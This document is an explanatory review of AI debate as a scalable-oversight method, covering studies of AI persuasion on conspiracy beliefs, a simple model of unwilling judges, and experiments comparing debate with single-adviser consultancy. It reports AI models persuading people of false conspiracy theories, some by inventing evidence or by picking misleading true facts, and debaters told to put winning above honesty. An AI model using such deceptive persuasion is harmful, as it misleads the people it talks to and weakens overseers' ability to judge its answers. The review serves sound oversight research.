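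The conversations reduced belief less among people who considered the theory more important to their view of the world. Among participants who rated it most important, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). This rating is the study's closest measure of attachment, but it does not show whether people want the theory to be true. A person may think a secret plot explains a great deal about the world and still be relieved to learn that it never happened.

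Later experiments examined why the conversations worked. *Just the facts* varied them in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. The researchers attribute it mainly to the facts and evidence the AI supplied. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A study published by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) extended the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which can be bound up with religious or ethnic identity, and again found that belief decreased.

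*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which much less evidence was available. They were run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025, when investigators had published little. Talking with an AI still reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about six compared with reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on factual argument than it did in conversations about older theories, and more often asked open questions and urged caution while little was known. A judge may therefore respond to a conversation that addresses their own reasons, as a fixed list of facts cannot, even when it contains little new evidence.

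The AI in these experiments had no opponent. Debate adds one, and it improved human judges' accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

### The same technique used to promote false claims

If people respond to good evidence, an AI arguing for the truth should be more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

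| Model and instructions | Fall in belief when the AI argued against | Rise in belief when the AI argued for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 points | 4.6 points |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as persuasive for the false side as for the true one, but it produced more large changes of mind when it argued against the theories. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

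Instructing the model to be accurate removed about two thirds of the false side's effect, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a judge who checked each statement separately would find little wrong.

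The fourth study tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when they argued for it. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points.

In the first two studies, participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial when it supported the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest a reason close to approval bias: people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against a theory was also questioning their judgement. However, across all four studies, counting only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the AI that argued against the theories received slightly higher ratings. People who were unsure about a theory also had less reason to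 resist than committed believers would, so we can learn little from these results about how easily an AI could talk someone out of a correct but firmly held belief.

### A simple model of an unwilling judge

A small model makes it easier to see what arguments can and cannot do. It is an illustration, and no experiment has estimated its numbers. Suppose a judge accepts an unwelcome answer if

prior log-odds + d × (evidence for) − (evidence against) > c

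The prior log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gave the answer at the start. Evidence is also on a logarithmic scale. If an argument is eight times as likely to turn up when the answer is correct as when it is wrong, it is 8-to-1 evidence and adds ln 8, or about 2.08. The factor d is the share of the unwelcome evidence that the judge counts, so at d = 0.5 the judge counts half of it. The threshold c is the harm to the judge from accepting the answer, such as the embarrassment of having resigned from a job for a plan that doesn't work. A neutral judge has d = 1 and c = 0, and accepts whatever seems more likely than not.

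Suppose the café rater initially gives a 20% chance that the plan leaves out the wages. The odds are 1 to 4, with a natural logarithm of −1.39. A critique then supplies 8-to-1 evidence that the wages are missing, and nobody argues for the other side. A neutral rater adds the full logarithm of that evidence, 2.08, and reaches 0.69, which is odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. A rater with d = 0.5 adds only half as much, 1.04, and reaches −0.35, or a 41% chance, so this rater still thinks the plan is probably sound.

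| Judge | d | c | Belief after the critique | Verdict | Evidence needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 0 | 67% | accepts | more than 4 to 1 |
| Discounts unwelcome evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 41% | rejects | more than 16 to 1 |
| Weighs evidence fairly, but finds acceptance costly | 1 | 1 | 67% | rejects | more than about 11 to 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 41% | rejects | more than about 118 to 1 |

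Halving d squares the strength of evidence required, raising it from 4:1 to 16:1. The judge in the third row gives the evidence its full weight and believes that the wages are probably missing. But at c = 1 the judge accepts an answer only at odds above e:1, a probability of about 73%, and so rejects one they consider 67% likely. A backfire effect would mean that d is negative, but Guess and Coppock's experiments are evidence against that. Eil and Rao's results suggest that d is below 1 for bad news about oneself, but Coutts's results do not.

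An argument can help by supplying more evidence for the unwelcome answer, as the AI did in the conspiracy conversations, or by weakening the case for the welcome one. Suppose a second debater tells the café rater that the $8,000 probably covers the wages already, and the rater treats this as 2-to-1 evidence for the welcome answer. A neutral judge's confidence in the unwelcome answer falls from 67% to 50%, and that of a judge with d = 0.5 falls from 41% to 26%. If the first debater refutes the claim completely, both judges return to their earlier confidence. But a judge who discounts unwelcome evidence may discount the refutation too, since it is also unwelcome.

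Argument might also change d. A debater could point out that the judge has dismissed a figure in the unwelcome answer but would have accepted it in a supplier's invoice. Experiments would need to test whether this leads people to weigh the evidence more fairly or to take offence. Their response may also depend on what they already think of the AI that makes the remark.

A dishonest debater can also use all these routes. In the model, evidence is whatever the judge takes to be evidence, so an invented figure counts as much as a real one if the judge can't tell them apart, as the conspiracy experiments show can happen.

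Arguments don't directly change c. They can outweigh it if they make the judge sure enough, but a judge who never becomes more than 90% sure will reject the answer whenever c is above 2.2, however good the arguments are. c can also matter when belief stays the same. In the fourth study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories changed what people were willing to post far more than arguments for them did, including among participants whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about sharing something that could be false. In that study, not wanting to be seen to be wrong favoured accuracy, whereas the café rater's reluctance works against accepting the correct answer.

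An experimenter could test for c by asking judges for a probability as well as a verdict. A judge who says the unwelcome answer is 67% likely to be correct but still rejects it has revealed c. If the judge says 41%, they may have discounted the evidence, or they may sincerely have started with a stronger belief that the answer was wrong. Some judges would probably lower their stated probability to fit their verdict. In the model, a bonus for accurate verdicts would offset c but might not change d.

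## How a debate runs, and when it helps a judge with no stake in the answer

Unlike the café rater, who hopes that the plan is sound, the judges in the early debate experiments had no stake in which answer was right. Most of them answered questions about short stories they had never read. Their results show how much debate can help a judge who is willing to accept either answer.

### The rules of the game

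Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game between two AI systems, which they call Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum. If Alice wins with probability p, Bob wins with probability 1 − p, so neither gains by leaving the other's lie unchallenged. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems for honesty instead. But nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, and the two systems could collude by telling lies that fit together.

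Developers would have one model play both sides, as Go programs do when they practise against themselves, and training would reinforce whatever wins. The judge's verdict therefore replaces the rater's preference used in RLHF. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a second model could learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

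Irving and colleagues give the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would choose Bob at first. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans toward Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge may feel sure at each stage and still be wrong, so the debate should end only when neither side can change the judge's mind again.

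Alice also has to stick to Alaska. If she switches to Hawaii halfway through, she concedes that Bali is better than Alaska, and should lose. This rule keeps debates short, because the two sides pursue one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to a holiday.

Irving and colleagues' central premise is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. They illustrate it with a debate about a photograph of a cat, which only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. Each new lie has to fit more facts, and in the end Alice can reveal a single pixel that settles the dispute. The team played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they stress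 that whether the premise holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Why a short exchange might settle a long question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,100 primes below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). The true number is 82,025, but the judge has no time to test a million numbers. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 82,100, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would never have had a false figure to point out.

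If both sides play perfectly, debates like this let a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. A judge with only one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where an answer is easy to check once supplied. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real judges are not algorithms. The proof assumes that the judge does the final check correctly and accepts the result, but a judge who badly wanted the count to be 82,100 might do neither.

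Later work found difficulties even with ideal judges. The honest debater in the original theory may need a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which a far smaller, polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a debater defending a wrong answer could also use an obfuscated argument, one so long and complicated that the honest opponent had no simple rebuttal, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

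The first experiment used images because the language models of 2018 were too weak to debate. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six, and the judge then chose which of the two digits fitted better. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though Irving and colleagues counted an image as lost if any of the nine possible lies worked. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

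Much of this gain came from making both sides state their answer first. When the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest program won on only 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues chose this setup because no AI system could yet out-think a person in conversation. Most later experiments also gave the debaters information the judge lacked, but used written texts instead of pictures.

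### Variants and the usual comparison

In a sequential debate, the debaters take turns, so the second speaker can respond to everything the first has said. In the digit experiment, the honest program won about three percentage points more often when it moved second. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing what the other is writing, which removes that advantage. In an interactive debate, the judge can also ask questions between rounds.

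Debates also differ in who chooses the answers. In the original game, Alice and Bob choose their own and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Most experimenters instead assign one side the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees a dispute, but it also means that the judge, unlike a person using a chatbot, knows that exactly one of the two answers is right.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, and the judge does not know whether it is. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single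 model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

However, an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also compare debate with a judge who answers without help. Debate could beat consultancy merely because a bad adviser misleads the judge, so to be worth using, it should also beat having no adviser.

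### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The first experiments with human debaters found no benefit. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard questions about short stories, with judges who had limited time to look at the story. Kenton and colleagues report that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, QuALITY, whose reading-comprehension questions people tend to get wrong after 45 seconds with the text but right with unlimited time. The judges could not see the story. They read the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed were genuine. They could also ask questions and continue the debate for as many rounds as they wanted, though this slightly lowered their score. The 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 undergraduates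 from New York University's debate team.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the experiment and the group of debaters changed during it. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and colleagues attributed the contrast with Parrish's results to the longer debates, the judges' questions, and the larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges.

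Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did so, but only 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

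AI debaters soon improved. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and the same kind of story questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and another copy of it picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and the total word limit was the same for debate and consultancy. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

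| Judges and advisers | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60% accuracy for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Letting human judges ask questions during debates made no difference to their accuracy. This is surprising, since questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear.

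Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI advisers were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more, while more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. RLHF also rewards models for winning approval, so a debate opponent could matter more as models improve. But these experiments selected among a model's arguments without training it on the verdicts, and training could have different effects.

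### What the judges were missing

Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%. The consultants' judges still did worse, because a consultant defending the wrong answer could leave out the passage that disproved it, while in a debate the opponent could quote it. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the mistakes in consultancies to evidence that the judge had failed to get from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74%.

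The most common fault in failed debates was that the debater with the correct answer overlooked important evidence or chose it badly. This contributed to 46% of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues', so judges in both often went wrong because they never saw the decisive lines.

The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments around them. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was more accurate with only verified quotations than with quotations and arguments together. It was less accurate with only arguments, since the side with the wrong answer could make things up. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because without it the judge would have no way to tell if a dishonest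 debater had invented a different story.

### When the judge can see everything

A text hidden from the judge gives debaters only one of the advantages that an advanced AI system might have over a person. Kenton and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, argue that relying on a hidden text limits what experiments can show about debate, because future systems may also reason better than their judges. Kenton's team therefore tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were all AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

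Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but its advantage over an unaided judge depended on the hidden article. With one, debate improved the accuracy of every judge except the weakest, although judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions without one, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | worse |
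| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | worse |

The two middle rows are the most informative because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate gave these judges little or no benefit. They suggest that models may be worse at judging debates because their training contains far more plain questions than debates.

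Kenton's team also analysed cases in which the AI defended the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use chatbots. A judge with a single adviser tended to accept that choice, right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a correct one. This is probably a good trade-off for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

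Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined what happens when the judge is much less capable than the debaters. They rated many models separately as debaters and as judges, on questions about common misconceptions and other topics. More capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters, perhaps because a stronger opponent cancels out a debater's skill. They then considered a supervised system 400 points ahead of its first overseer on Chatbot Arena's scale, a gap at which the scale's formula predicts that visitors would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. They estimated that debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, even if models of intermediate strength bridged the gap step by step.

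A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate implies that debate would be almost useless across such a gap. The estimate rests on lines fitted to the models' ratings and on a measure of general ability based on visitors' votes, which the preference data shows partly reward agreeable answers. Still, the decline is a problem for a method meant to help people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

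A more recent experiment shows how debate can help even when no text is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and summarise the results in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debates, a second copy of the model independently decided whether the answer was correct and argued for its view. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then gave a verdict. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which weighs correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

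Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made almost no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

One of the successes involved a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a requested total. The program rejected a request only if the total was smaller than the number of points. The judge tried the sample inputs, which worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that n points always give a total of at least 2n − 1. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. This showed the judge where to look in the information it already had, and after working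 through the case it changed its verdict.

In one of the failures, the critic correctly said that a program would give the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge drew up a table of checks showing that the program handled zero as a special case, though the code had no such case, and confidently kept its original verdict. An AI judge with nothing at stake can therefore ignore a correct objection that is easy to check. Someone who saw only the verdict might have mistaken this error for reluctance to accept bad news.

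### Whether the back-and-forth matters

In theory, debate depends on rebuttals because each round is supposed to narrow the dispute, but with AI judges, later rounds have added little. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first message, and the judge gave the same verdict as with the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases for the three pairs that had benefited from debate.

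Human judges may need more rounds. In a quarter of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. Parrish's shortest debates also had no second round. None of the experiments covered here varied the number of rounds for human judges while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear whether people benefit from rebuttals or only from the evidence that comes with them.

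Most of these debates were also less structured than the theory requires. In the experiments, debaters wrote whatever they thought would persuade, and the judge weighed the entire transcript instead of ruling on one small claim at the end, as the judge does in the prime-number game. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this approach in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The tree example suggests that debates work better when they lead to a claim the judge can check.

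### Missing information and unwillingness

Debate has helped neutral judges most when it supplied a passage they could not read or a test case they had not thought of. Lack of such information was the main obstacle for the human judges in these experiments. Before reading any arguments, Michael and colleagues' judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A leaderboard ranked them by accuracy, and they had no reason to prefer one answer about a science fiction story over another. Michael and colleagues say they did not test judges with strong prior views or confirmation bias.

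For a judge with no stake in the answer, the prior log-odds are close to zero, d (the share of unwelcome evidence that counts) should be close to 1, and c (the harm of accepting the answer) close to 0. Suppose a debate supplies 5-to-1 evidence for the correct answer. A neutral judge who starts at 50% ends at 83% and accepts it. A judge with d = 0.5 and c = 1 who also starts at 50% reaches only 69%, short of the 73% this judge needs to accept an unwelcome answer, and so rejects it. An experiment with only neutral judges would have counted this debate as a success, although the same debate fails to persuade the second judge.

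The café rater also differs from a judge who has never seen the story, because the plan is the rater's own and the rater can inspect every figure in it. A debater can still help by pointing to the missing wages, as the critic did with the tree. But if the rater has already noticed the gap and hopes it doesn't matter, the debater may have no hidden information left to reveal.

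## Debate before judges whose beliefs oppose the correct answer

Two experiments have tested debate on judges whose initial beliefs favored the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold strong views, while Carro and colleagues used scientific subjects that few people know much about. Both compared debate with consultancy and asked judges for an answer before and after each session, so correction and reversal rates can be calculated for both protocols.

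### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Each judge assessed up to 15 factual claims related to the survey questions. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. Another was that pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness. Judges said whether the claim was true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument, commenting on each, and then answered again. A session took about 11 minutes.

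The researchers randomly assigned a side to the lone adviser in each consultancy. Under both protocols, they told the AI systems to put winning ahead of complete honesty. The systems could cite web pages that the judge could not open, and the researchers had added pages of misinformation supporting the false version of each claim. A judge might therefore see confident citations on both sides and be unable to check any of them, whereas judges in the story experiments could rely on verified quotations.

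| Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, and judges were more confident afterward than their accuracy justified.

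### Correcting wrong judges and protecting right ones

Among mainstream judges, debate corrected about 43% of wrong answers and consultancy about 42%, but the reversal rate was 13% for debate and 36% for consultancy.

Suppose that 64 of 100 judgments by mainstream judges start out right, which is close to the average for all judges. Debate corrects 15 of the 36 wrong judgments and turns 8 of the right ones wrong, so 71 end up right. Consultancy also corrects 15 but turns 23 wrong, so 56 end up right. The 15-point difference matches the one Rahman and colleagues report for mainstream judges, and practically all of it comes from debate turning fewer right judgments wrong.

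The consultancy figures also suggest how readily people gave in to a lone adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. Judges who started with the right answer had little reason to abandon it when the adviser agreed, so nearly all their reversals probably happened when the adviser disagreed. If so, their 36% reversal rate means that about 72% of them gave in when the adviser argued for the wrong answer. By the same reasoning, about 84% of judges who started with the wrong answer gave in when the adviser argued for the right one.

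If these estimates are roughly correct, mainstream judges were easy to persuade and not very good at telling when they should be. The estimates also imply that the opposing debater kept some judges from switching to the correct answer. In the debates, judges who started out wrong heard arguments for both the correct answer and their original one, and only 43% switched. A truthful adviser working alone would have corrected about twice as many.

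How much this matters depends on how often the adviser is right. If judges reacted in the same way to a more reliable adviser, an adviser who was right about 70% of the time would match debate for these mainstream judges. For judges who all started out wrong, an adviser would only need to be right slightly more than half the time. Current chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, which is another reason to treat consultancy as a weak baseline. But a model trained on raters' approval might learn to argue for whatever raters already believe, and judges who follow a wrong adviser 72% of the time offer little protection against that.

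### Whether debate helped the sceptics

Sceptics were 4.7 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Among mainstream judges the gap was 15.2 points. The study's abstract cites the 4.7 points when it says that debate helps sceptics who start out wrong, but the figure compares the final accuracy of all sceptics under the two protocols, so it does not measure how often those who started out wrong changed to the correct answer.

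The results also do not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a regression that allowed the effect of the protocol to depend on the judge's beliefs. They estimated that debate improved the odds of a correct verdict 1.55 times as much for mainstream judges, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). The two groups were about equally accurate after debates, but mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptics after consultancies. Perhaps sceptics were more suspicious of a lone AI adviser, though the difference in accuracy could also be due to chance.

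The label "sceptic" also predicts a judge's answers less well than one might expect. Judges overall began with about 62% of their answers right. The rates for mainstream judges fit a starting accuracy of about 64%, so sceptics can't have been far below 60%. Some of the claims have no obvious connection with scepticism. Someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to doubt that men often develop more antibodies than women, or that the ability to fly helped bats evolve protection against viruses. In many sessions, therefore, the sceptic's beliefs did not oppose the correct answer. A stricter test would use only true claims that the judge's beliefs contradict and false claims that they support.

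Another weakness is that all 68 judges took part in consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, although they started only two points higher and so did not know noticeably more. Some of the fall in reversals could come from this selection rather than from the opponent. Each person also judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less independent evidence than 448 separate people would.

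The version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds human judges on claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects. The gap for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the 4% is presumably for climate change, where debate may have helped less.

The debaters won mostly by citing evidence. Two language models searched the transcripts for persuasion strategies, and both identified the use of conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies. Attempts to build rapport, show empathy or tell stories were rare. The AI systems began with no information about the human judges' beliefs, whereas in the conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the AI started from each person's own reasons for believing the theory. The COVID-19 debates therefore show how people respond to competing citations,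 but provide little evidence on whether a debater could make an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept by addressing the judge's particular doubts.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem with practice by giving each participant only one session. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including exoplanets, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements that matched them.

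One false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. A person who believes this should also tend to get a more specific question about American policy in the 1970s wrong. They might say that the government funded research into supersonic passenger flight and gave up because it was not viable. The correct answer was that the United States banned such flights, which restricted an existing market.

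Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate about aircraft, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The other, which had to argue throughout that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle the question immediately, but one who has never heard of it has to decide whether to believe the first debater, because the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

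Before the session, participants chose between the two general statements and then between the two specific ones. The researchers classified participants by the first choice and scored them on the second. They removed some responses at random where one type of judge was too common. The table gives numbers of judges, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
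| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Correction rate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Reversal rate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests (p = 0.028), but the small decline under consultancy was not. The correction rates matched the pattern among the mainstream judges on COVID-19. Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the wrong judges as debate did, and debate did better only because it misled fewer of the right ones. The difference in reversal rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.001 before adjustment for multiple tests). Because the two experiments gave similar results with different subjects, AI models and designs, the selection of judges is less likely to explain the COVID-19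 result.

### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and a significant improvement under only one of the two protocols does not establish that it is better. On their figures, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24 points and a p-value of about 0.3. The experiment therefore leaves open whether debate leads more judges to the correct answer than consultancy does.

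The debate judges also started out less accurate than the consultancy judges (41% right against 51%), partly because fewer of them held the correct general belief (51% against 60%). If half the judges in each group had started with the right answer, each protocol's correction and reversal rates would have left 62% right after debate and 49% after consultancy. This adjustment makes debate's advantage larger than it is in the raw comparison, but it assumes that the rates would have stayed the same in a group with a different mix of beliefs.

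By the same calculation, consultancy would have done slightly better than debate in any group where fewer than about 15% of judges started out right, because it corrected a larger share of the judges who started out wrong. The correction rates are too uncertain for that threshold to be precise. Still, debate has most clearly helped by keeping people from abandoning a right answer they already held, whereas approval bias does its damage among people who are rejecting the right answer.

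In addition to the 92 judges above, 232 participants in this study read a debate and gave an individual verdict before joining a group discussion. Across all 324 verdicts, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with a correction rate of 35% and a reversal rate of 16%. The gain of 10 points is smaller than the 16 points in the main debate condition, and in one of the added groups it was less than 4 points. The larger sample strengthens the evidence that debate improves people's answers on these subjects, but it also suggests that the improvement is smaller than 16 points.

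### The judges with the mistaken belief

The judges most relevant to unwelcome answers are those with a mistaken general belief. In the main debate condition, accuracy among these 45 judges rose from 20% to 44%. Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.163 for this change after adjusting for the number of tests, and they advise reading the results for each belief group as descriptive.

The larger sample allows a closer look:

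| General belief | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (181 judges) | 65% | 70% | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Mistaken (143 judges) | 28% | 44% | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate in both groups. Under the simple model of an unwilling judge, this result shows no sign that people discounted evidence because it contradicted their general belief. If they had, the second group's rate should have been clearly lower.

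However, judges with the mistaken belief also abandoned right answers fairly often. A group that starts at 28% correct will improve if its members switch answers at random. If 31% of these judges had switched at random, about 32 wrong answers would have become right and 13 right answers wrong. The actual numbers were 34 and 11. By contrast, judges with the correct general belief were three times as likely to switch when they were wrong as when they were right, so random switching can't explain their improvement.

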